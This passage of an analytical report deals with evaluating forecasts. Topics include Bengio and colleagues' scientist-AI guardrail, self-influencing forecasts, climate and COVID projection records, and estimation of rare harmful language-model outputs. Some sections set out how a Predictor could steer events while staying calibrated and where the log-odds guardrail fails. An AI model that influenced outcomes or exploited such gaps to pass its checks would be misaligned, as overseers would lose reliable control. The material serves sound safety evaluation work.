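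No operator should release a random 5% of requests for help with toxins. The alternatives are simulations, isolated test environments and expert review, but each can share the Predictor's mistakes about how the harm would happen.

The scientist AI's design also limits how developers may use the results. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between versions of the Predictor by their errors after deployment, since a version could score well by influencing events instead of predicting them. Outcomes may enter training only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later run. An evaluator can still use them to measure the errors, but a developer who kept retraining until the deployment record looked good might again favor, to some extent, versions that influence events.

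### Forecasts that change their outcomes

A published forecast can also affect the event it is about. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a fuel shortage if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a probability q sends drivers to fill their tanks, which raises the chance to 0.1 + 0.5q. A forecast of 0.10 then makes the real chance 0.15. A forecast of 0.20 makes it exactly 0.20. Bengio and colleagues want released forecasts to have this property, which they write as a fixed-point condition:

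q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The released number must still be the Predictor's answer once it takes the effect of the release into account.

Meeting this condition doesn't make a forecast harmless, since publishing 0.20 has doubled the chance of a shortage. Bengio and colleagues therefore add the guardrail's comparison between releasing an answer and withholding it. For a harmful event H and a context c, such as the earlier questions, it is

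logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))

where the logit is the log-odds, and negative results count as zero. If the shortage is the harmful event, the difference is about 0.81, and the system withholds the forecast if that reaches the chosen threshold.

This comparison assumes that silence is the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. Suppose people facing a flood have a 40% chance of injury if the system gives no advice and 41% if it gives poor advice. The log-odds rise by only 0.04, so the poor advice would pass almost any threshold, even if good advice would have cut the risk to 5%.

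Some forecasts have several fixed points. If depositors panic whenever the published chance of a bank run is 0.5 or more, the real chance might be 0.95 after such a forecast and 0.05 after a lower one, so both 0.05 and 0.95 are fixed points. Across a hundred such banks, publishing 0.95 would lead to about 95 runs, and publishing 0.05 would lead to about five. Both forecasts would be well calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, but the higher one would cause about 90 more runs. Bengio and colleagues propose that the software around the Predictor choose between such forecasts by explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

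There may also be no fixed point. If drivers crowd onto a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is below 0.5 and avoid it otherwise, the real chance might be 0.8 after a low forecast and 0.2 after a high one. Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the forecast that comes closest to the real chance it produces. Here that is 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.3. A fixed point can be missing only if the real chance jumps at some forecast instead of changing smoothly.

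In another of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the released forecast sets the chance of moving right, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A system could keep the marker near position 10 with perfect calibration by forecasting 0.75 whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right.

As a safeguard, Bengio and colleagues require a symmetry in the training process, which must treat equally probable futures alike. If the Predictor had the same symmetry, an answer of 0.75 at position −5 would mean an answer of 0.25 at position 5. It then couldn't steer towards 10, because that would require a push to the right from both positions. They acknowledge that it could still steer towards 0, and that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's answers.

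Evaluators can at least test whether the Predictor correctly predicts how its own forecasts affect outcomes. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. An evaluator could hold back some of those cases for testing. For real but low-stakes questions, the operator could decide at random whether to release each answer, then compare the difference in outcomes between released and withheld answers with the difference the Predictor predicted. Randomizing the release is better than randomizing the forecast probability, which would mean publishing forecasts the system didn't make.

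Measuring small effects requires a lot of data. Reliably detecting a rise in harm from 2% to 3% takes nearly 4,000 released answers and as many withheld ones. If people pass forecasts on to each other, the operator also has to randomize whole towns or weeks instead of single answers. Everyone in the country would see a forecast of a national bank run, so there would be no comparison group.

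## Climate and epidemic projections beyond observed conditions

Climate and epidemic researchers have to predict conditions that nobody has measured, such as a much warmer world or a country facing a new virus variant. They can't run a controlled experiment on the whole planet, and decisions about emissions can't wait until 2100 for the results to be observed. Researchers often use projections, which estimate what would happen if a stated scenario came true, whereas forecasts estimate what will happen. The scenario might specify future emissions or the share of people who get vaccinated.

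A projection can miss because its scenario or its model was wrong. Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions a week if 80% of people get vaccinated and 15,000 if 60% do. If 60% get vaccinated and admissions reach 15,000, the 80% projection is 5,000 too low even though the model is exactly right. If 60% get vaccinated and admissions are 10,000, the 80% projection matches the outcome, but only because the model's error cancelled the error in assumed vaccination.

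The cleanest way to separate these errors is to rerun the model with the conditions that occurred. Where that is impractical, evaluators can adjust the projection using a known relationship between conditions and outcomes, or score only the scenarios that were close to what happened. A Predictor's forecast of warming would also depend on both its guess about emissions and its understanding of the climate. An evaluator who recorded its forecasts under several emissions scenarios, as well as its overall forecast, could later find out which part was wrong.

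### Old climate projections and the warming that followed

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) tested 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each with the measured warming from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. This is a stronger test than reproducing past temperatures, because modellers may have adjusted uncertain parameters to fit the past.

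A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. On the plain rate of warming, 10 of the 17 projections passed, four were too high, and three were too low.

Some of these errors came from emissions, which depend on politics and economic growth as well as physics. To correct for them, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. They calculated

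implied transient climate response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the result is 1.85°C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

The correction made a big difference to a well-known 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Their "most plausible" scenario, B, overestimated warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, largely because of methane and halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

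Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a projection only as accurate as predicting no change.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
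| First UN climate panel report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

More projections passed after the correction, but the average skill stayed the same. Several models from the 1970s had been right partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. They ignored the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which made them too sensitive, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The correction also adds uncertainty about the actual forcing, which widens the interval and makes the test easier to pass.

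The correction assumes that temperature responds roughly in proportion to forcing, but this assumption fails for Hansen's Scenario C, in which forcing stops growing after 2000. Scenarios A and B, which came from the same model as C, passed, while C failed.

RealClimate (2019), a climate science blog, argued that the results should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for global average temperature, since the relationship between forcing and warming remained accurate for decades after publication. But the 17 projections are far from 17 independent tests, because they share one planet's temperature record and three of them share a model. The comparison tests the size of the trend, so it also provides little evidence about whether a stated 90% range would contain the truth 90% of the time.

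### Ice ages and stand-in Earths

Past climates can test a model under conditions very different from today's. During the last ice age, carbon dioxide was lower and ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. A model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide will tend to simulate that period as too cold. This test is less precise than a comparison with thermometer readings, because scientists infer ancient temperatures from evidence such as sediments. A model that simulates the ice age cooling correctly may also still get future warming wrong.

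Researchers can also use one model as a stand-in for the real Earth. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, describe how such a perfect-model test works:

1. Remove one model from the collection and treat its simulated history as if it were measurements.
2. Select or weight the other models by how well they match that history.
3. Use them to predict the 21st century, and compare the result with the removed model's own simulation.
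4. Repeat with each of the other models as the stand-in.

These tests can show which past measurements help predict the future. In one test that Abramowitz and colleagues review, selecting models by their average temperatures in 1956–2013 improved both the fit to the past and the predictions for 2013–2100. Selecting them by their warming trends improved only the fit to the past. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* had more success with trends, using a method that weighted newer models by their global trends for 1970–2014 and their independence. The method performed well when each simulation in turn served as the observations. The studies used different models and methods, which may explain the disagreement, so each method needs to be tested separately.

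If every model leaves out the same process, the stand-in Earth leaves it out too, and the test can't reveal the omission. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore consider a perfect-model test necessary but not sufficient. They also advise removing obvious duplicate models first, because a near-copy of the stand-in would predict it unrealistically well.

A related method, the emergent constraint, uses a quantity that can be measured today and that correlates with future warming across the models. Suppose models that simulate recent warming of 0.2°C per decade reach about 2.5°C by 2100, and models that simulate 0.3°C per decade reach about 4°C. If the measured rate is 0.2°C, the 4°C projections become less credible. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) warns that this regression treats the models as independent data points, which they often aren't. Researchers can check whether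 the relationship also appears in the next generation of models, but those models may reuse much of the old code.

### Models that warmed too much

The share of climate models that give a result can be a poor estimate of its probability. One example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of the models in CMIP6, the sixth round of an international comparison, had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. But a 2020 review that combined temperature records, ancient climates and studies of physical processes put the 90% range at 2.2–4.9°C, which leaves only about a 5% chance of a higher value.

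The most sensitive models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble with that too. The newer models simulated ice, water and clouds in more sophisticated ways, and Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Climate simulations* that individual improvements can change a model's sensitivity. Making one part of a model more realistic doesn't guarantee better predictions overall.

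The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, responded by combining the models with other evidence instead of counting them equally. Its estimates of warming by 2100 were 0.2–0.7°C lower than the simple CMIP6 average, depending on the emissions scenario. Carbon Brief suggests that other researchers get similar results by keeping only models with a transient climate response of 1.4–2.2°C, which removes about 40% of them. Researchers can also compare all the models at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, and estimate separately when the world will reach it. The hot models are still useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes.

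A good match to the global average can also hide regional errors. Since about 1980, for instance, parts of the eastern tropical Pacific have warmed little or cooled slightly, while most models simulated clear warming there. Someone who needs a regional projection therefore has to check regional trends too.

### Models that share code

Agreement between 30 climate models would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Averaging them would then reduce the typical error to about 18% of a single model's. But if the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, the average of n models is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

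n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 3. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise it above 3.3.

Many climate models share code or components. *ClimateSet* (2023) notes that the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric component as the British HadGEM3 models. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma et al., 2023) traced the code of CMIP models to 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate properties. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) reports that this analysis covered 167 models from 38 centres. Research groups also share literature, evaluation data and simplified descriptions of processes such as cloud formation, so models with no common code can still have the same errors.

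Counting related models separately can change a probability. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimated the chance of passing 2°C of warming under a moderate-emissions scenario. The estimate was 72% with 13 models selected to limit duplication and 85% with all 24 available models.

All models should agree on well-established physics, such as the laws of motion, so this agreement is harmless. Independence between models matters for processes that observations don't fully constrain. It is hard to measure, because two models may reach the same result in different ways.

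If we choose only the models that best match past observations, several of them may still be near-copies. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study which found that selecting models by performance alone could give a worse average than selecting them at random. In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (2020), Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues weighted models by both performance and independence, which lowered the projected warming.

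The spread among climate models is not a reliable measure of uncertainty. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) argued that an earlier generation's spread was probably too narrow because the models shared defects. In CMIP6, the hot models pushed the top of the range too high. An evaluator who compares a Predictor's answer with those of several language models should be just as cautious about treating their agreement as independent confirmation, because those models learned from much of the same text.

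### Epidemic forecasts a few weeks ahead

Epidemic forecasts can be checked against outcomes much sooner than climate projections. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 28 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams. The models predicted weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021.

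The hub's ensemble, which combined the eligible forecasts, did best. Its 95% intervals contained the reported deaths 90% of the time. For the other 27 models, this interval coverage ranged from 31% to 93%, with a median of 78%. The ensemble's error was also 39% lower than that of a baseline that repeated the latest week's deaths with a range based on past changes. (The error measure was the weighted interval score, a proper score that penalizes wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.)

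Coverage averaged 90%, but the forecasts often failed when the trend was changing quickly. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including ones in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, coverage was at least 95%, but only because the intervals were very wide.

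Hospitals need the most warning just before a surge, so this weakness is more serious than it appears from the average. But scoring only the surges would favour a model that constantly predicted extremes, as with record-breaking heat. Cramer and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both overall performance and performance at important moments.

Forecast errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because they underestimated how much deaths could rise. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* focused its evaluation on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because changing restrictions affect longer forecasts more. Its ensemble had good coverage but didn't clearly beat the individual models.

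### Epidemic projections months ahead

For longer-term planning, a separate US hub asked modellers what would happen under specific scenarios. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) examined 14 rounds of projections published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant.

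Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios. Where data existed, the observed value fell between the low and high assumptions in 14 of 19 cases. But in half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

They then scored the models only on the scenarios closest to reality, and only for the weeks before an unanticipated variant became dominant. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. The table compares the two hubs' results for deaths.

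| | Forecast Hub | Scenario Modeling Hub |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead | 1–4 weeks | 12–52 weeks |
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 90% | 78% |
| Median coverage of the other models | 78% | 42% |

The ensemble's 95% intervals covered 79% of outcomes for cases and 80% for hospitalizations, similar to their coverage for deaths. About 21% of outcomes fell outside intervals that should have missed only 5%, so Howerton and colleagues are generous in describing the ensemble's coverage as near its target.

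The ensemble did much better than the individual models partly because it preserved the differences between their forecasts. Suppose one model's interval for weekly deaths is 90 to 110 and another's is 190 to 210. Averaging the endpoints gives 140 to 160, which overlaps neither interval. The hub instead averaged the probabilities, after dropping the highest and lowest values, so its intervals could cover both ranges, which helps only if at least one model is roughly right.

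Even in the scenarios closest to reality, the ensemble correctly identified only 24% of the periods when cases, hospitalizations or deaths were rising. It did worst on the Delta wave in 2021. The scenarios covered a range that included Delta's actual transmissibility, but vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behaviour. The ensemble did much better on the first Omicron wave, when early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios and behaviour stayed fairly stable.

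The evaluation also did not fully separate scenario error from model error. If it had, and the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios closest to reality should have scored best. They did so in only 57% of the comparisons, which suggests that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the old models with the conditions that later occurred, which might give a better assessment.

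### Why climate is easier to extrapolate

Climate and epidemic projections differ mainly in what stays the same outside the observed range. Carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2080 by the same physics as today, although clouds and other feedbacks remain uncertain. This is why models from the 1970s could project decades of warming, and why a simple ratio could correct for much of the error in their forcing. Epidemic models also contain stable mechanisms, such as infection building immunity, but a new variant can change how fast that immunity fades, and no known law predicts how millions of people will react to rising deaths.

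An alarming epidemic forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, because people may respond by staying at home. Climate projections can influence emissions too, but evaluators can measure emissions afterwards and correct for them. In several of the scenario hub's rounds, however, Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check whether restrictions and other protective measures had matched the scenario.

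## Estimates of rare and unprecedented events

A guardrail meant to prevent rare disasters has to estimate very small probabilities accurately. If it lets through ten million actions, a one-in-a-million risk per action means about ten disasters, while a one-in-a-billion risk means a 1% chance of one. It takes a long time to tell these risks apart by observing outcomes.

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and sees no disasters. If each trial has a probability p of disaster, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. With a thousand disaster-free trials, the evaluator can only claim that the risk is below 0.3%. Claiming that it is below one in a million requires about three million. If one disaster occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the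 one-in-a-million claim requires about 4.7 million trials.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator gets three million trials by rewording each of 3,000 requests a thousand times, those trials may be worth little more than 3,000 independent ones, which would only give a bound of 0.1%.

A forecaster can still have good reasons for a probability far below 3/n. Astronomers can give an asteroid a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth without watching three million similar asteroids, because they can calculate its orbit. But then people have to trust the calculation instead of a track record.

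### Scores that barely register small probabilities

The usual scores are also insensitive to errors in small probabilities. Suppose the true rate of disaster is 0.001 per question. The table shows how much worse each of three wrong forecasts scores than the correct one, on average per question.

| Forecast | Extra Brier score | Extra log score | Adjustable loss, α = 1.5 | Adjustable loss, α = 2 |
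|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (1,000 times too low) | 0.0000010 | 0.0059 | 59 | 992 |
| 0.0001 (10 times too low) | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 (10 times too high) | 0.0000810 | 0.0067 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The Brier score penalises the forecast that is ten times too high about 81 times as much as the one that is a thousand times too low. Even the log score penalises the overestimate slightly more. A developer who used either score to choose between versions of a Predictor could pick one that badly underestimates rare disasters.

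Luck makes this worse, because in a set of 1,000 such questions there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens. If none does, the forecaster who said one in a million does better on both scores than the one who gave the correct probability.

The last two columns use a loss from Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For a true probability q and a forecast p, it is

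∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from q to p

With α = 0, this is half the squared error. Raising α gives more weight to errors near zero. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same for a forecast ten times too high as for one ten times too low, and above 1.5 it is larger for underestimates. The small constant ε, which the table omits, keeps the loss finite when a forecast is exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu then divide by q^(2 − α), so that a tenfold error gives about the same loss whether the event's probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Evaluators can do this only in tests where they know the true probability.

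### Judging only the disasters that happened

People usually judge forecasts after a disaster, but if evaluators look only at the disasters that happened, the best strategy is always to predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this problem with the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. The same problem affects scores for forecasts of heat records and epidemic surges.

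They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, the "unconditional" forecaster always predicted the long-run average, and the "extremist" took the perfect forecast and added 2.5 times the outcomes' standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
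|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes.

Evaluators can avoid this by grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome. For example, they can take all the actions that a Predictor gave a risk of about 0.001 and count how many caused harm. Lerch and colleagues also discuss weighted proper scores, which put more weight on extreme values without discarding the other cases.

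Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that expected scores can't fully show how fast probabilities shrink as events get more extreme, because two forecasts can score almost the same while giving extreme events very different probabilities. Suppose the chance that a flood does more than x million dollars of damage is 1/x² (for x ≥ 1) in one flood out of a thousand, and e^(−x) in the rest. Weather services score forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A forecaster who ignores the unusual floods has an expected CRPS only 0.0000003 worse than a perfect forecaster's 0.5, but underestimates the chance of damage above 20 million dollars by a factor of about 1,200, and above 100 million by a factor of more than 10³⁶.

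This limit applies to the shape of the tail. An evaluator can still use a proper score for some other questions about extremes, such as whether damage will exceed 20 million dollars. But as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, evaluating rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

### Small probabilities inside the guardrail

The margin that Bengio and colleagues recommend for approximation error in the scientist AI's design has a similar problem with small probabilities. Suppose an evaluator knows that Q is always within 0.01 of P_n. If Q returns 0.001, P_n could be anything from 0 to 0.011, so the evaluator can't tell whether the risk is one in a million or one in a thousand. No value of Q could guarantee that P_n is below 0.001, because Q would have to be below −0.009. For rare disasters, the operator instead needs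 a bound on the ratio of Q to P_n, such as a guarantee that they are within a factor of two of each other.

The guardrail uses log-odds, and therefore ratios, to compare releasing an answer with withholding it. If releasing an answer raises the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand, the log-odds rise by 6.9. But log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues first clip every probability to between ε and 1 − ε, without specifying ε. If ε is 0.001, both risks become 0.001 and the calculated increase is zero, so the system releases an answer that makes disaster a thousand times more likely.

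A much smaller ε avoids this, but makes the guardrail sensitive to tiny errors. Suppose the risk is one in a million whether the answer is given or withheld, but Q returns one in a hundred million for withholding it. The log-odds appear to rise by 4.6, so the guardrail might block a harmless answer. The number format also limits how small a probability can be, because the design stores each one with a fixed number of bits. With 16 bits, for instance, the smallest probability above zero is about 0.000015.

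Even with exact probabilities, limiting the rise in log-odds does not limit expected harm. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would release an answer that raises the risk from 20% to 35% (a log-odds rise of 0.77) but withhold one that raises it from one in a billion to three in a billion (a rise of 1.1). An operator would probably want a separate limit on the absolute increase in risk.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

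A very small probability usually comes from an argument, such as a physical theory or an engineering calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result holds only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A risk report gives P(X given A), but its readers need

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

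Suppose a report gives the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, that possibility adds a risk of one in a million, making the total about a thousand times the reported figure. If the reported risk had been 10%, allowing for the same flaw would have made almost no difference.

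The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or transcription errors that may not have changed the conclusions.

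To make the estimate less arbitrary, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate given the theory, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 98% chance of being sound. Calculations can fail in simple ways. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

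Some people feared that collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published a probability for this, but the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the safety argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, the risk is 10^−12, or 10^28 times the quoted figure. This estimate depends almost entirely on two rough guesses, so making the original calculation more precise would not improve it.

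A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Two independent arguments that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed will both be flawed only one time in a million. If both depend on a theory that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are flawed is at least one in 10,000. The collider's safety case combines different kinds of argument. Theory predicts that such a black hole would evaporate almost instantly. Cosmic rays have also been causing collisions at higher energies for billions of years, and the dense stars that black holes should have destroyed if they didn't evaporate still exist.

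Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. A harder problem is that nobody has a good way to estimate P(X given not A), the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. Choosing the chance of harm under "none of the above" involves the same difficulty.

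In a guardrail, a crude allowance for flawed arguments can also hide the effect of an action. Suppose releasing an answer raises the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in ten million, a rise of 4.6 in log-odds. If the operator adds one in a million to both figures as the allowance, the rise shrinks to 0.09. The operator therefore has to estimate separately, for releasing and for withholding the answer, how likely harm would be if the argument were wrong. Taking these estimates from the Predictor would not provide an independent check, because the same error could affect all the figures.

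### Fault trees, near misses and the nuclear record

Engineers can avoid running millions of trials by breaking a disaster down into smaller failures that they can test separately. A fault tree shows which combinations of these failures would cause the disaster. For example, suppose a reactor overheats only if its main pump and its backup pump both fail, and each fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. Engineers could support the figure for each pump with about 3,000 failure-free trials instead of testing the whole system three million times.

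The saving depends on the pumps failing independently. If 5% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a flood, both fail about 51 times in a million. Testing the pumps separately can't reveal this. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami flooded backup generators for several reactors. A fault tree also covers only the failures that its builders thought of.

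Nuclear power is one of the few fields where people can compare such estimates with a long record. The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study used fault trees to estimate about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about one accident. There have been three accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down.

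If the 1975 rate were correct, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The record is evidence, but not proof, that the estimate was too low. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300. The comparison is rough because the study analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different. Including core damage at early and experimental reactors would raise the count.

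The record is little help in checking estimates for newer designs, some of which are below one core melt per million reactor-years. The about 440 reactors in operation would take almost 7,000 years to accumulate the three million reactor-years needed to support that figure.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

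To estimate the probability of a disaster from near misses, someone has to judge how likely each one was to become a disaster. If 50 near misses occurred in 10,000 reactor-years, and each had a 1% chance of becoming a meltdown, the implied rate would be one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. The 1% comes from a model or from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the risk estimates for the space shuttle *Challenger* were not based on large statistical trials either, and that probabilities in risk management are often contested expert assessments. The method also misses disasters that have no warning signs, and better reporting of near misses can make a system look more dangerous. A guardrail's operator could count as near misses the harmful actions that the Predictor allowed but a human reviewer stopped, provided the reviewer recognised the harm.

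### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Extreme-value methods use the worst cases in a small test to estimate what would happen in a larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to harmful outputs from language models. A model may comply with a dangerous request only once in 100,000 attempts. This probability of compliance, which the paper calls the request's elicitation probability, is informative about risk even when the model refuses throughout the test.

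Jones and colleagues' method assumes that, for the riskiest queries, −ln p follows a power law, where p is the elicitation probability. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a p of at least 0.000001, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 0.0001. At these two thresholds, −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives 6.1 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the riskiest in 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. In practice, they fitted the power law to the ten highest values in the test.

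The researchers tried the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were very far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (averaged on a logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

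They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63%. Testing only for queries that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test and assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt instead. Extrapolation also requires the tail to keep the same shape, and Brehmer and Strokorb showed that this kind of property can't be verified with scores. The weather model trained without strong cyclones suggests that milder cases may not contain the necessary information.

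### Outputs too rare to sample

Other researchers try to estimate the probability of a specific rare output directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) will be a model's top prediction on random input. The models were very small, with one to four layers. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed the estimation methods far less computation.

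One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger a rare output, then corrects for how much more often those inputs appear in the search than in normal use. Suppose the search triggers the output in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and each triggering input is a million times rarer in normal use than in the search. The estimated probability is then 0.1 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in ten million. If the search misses a whole class of triggering inputs, the estimate can be far too low, with no sign of the error.

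Another approach uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It splits the activations from real inputs into two parts and recombines them, so n inputs yield n² combinations to check. This assumes the two parts are independent. In Wu and Hilton's results for two of the models, importance sampling did best. Its average loss was 2.2 in one model and 3.2 in the other, compared with 6.5 and 6.9 for guessing the same probability for every token.

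But those losses make the methods look more accurate than they are. Wu and Hilton's loss function is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which nobody would have for a deployed model. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this adjustment, on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The importance sampling methods often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so they returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

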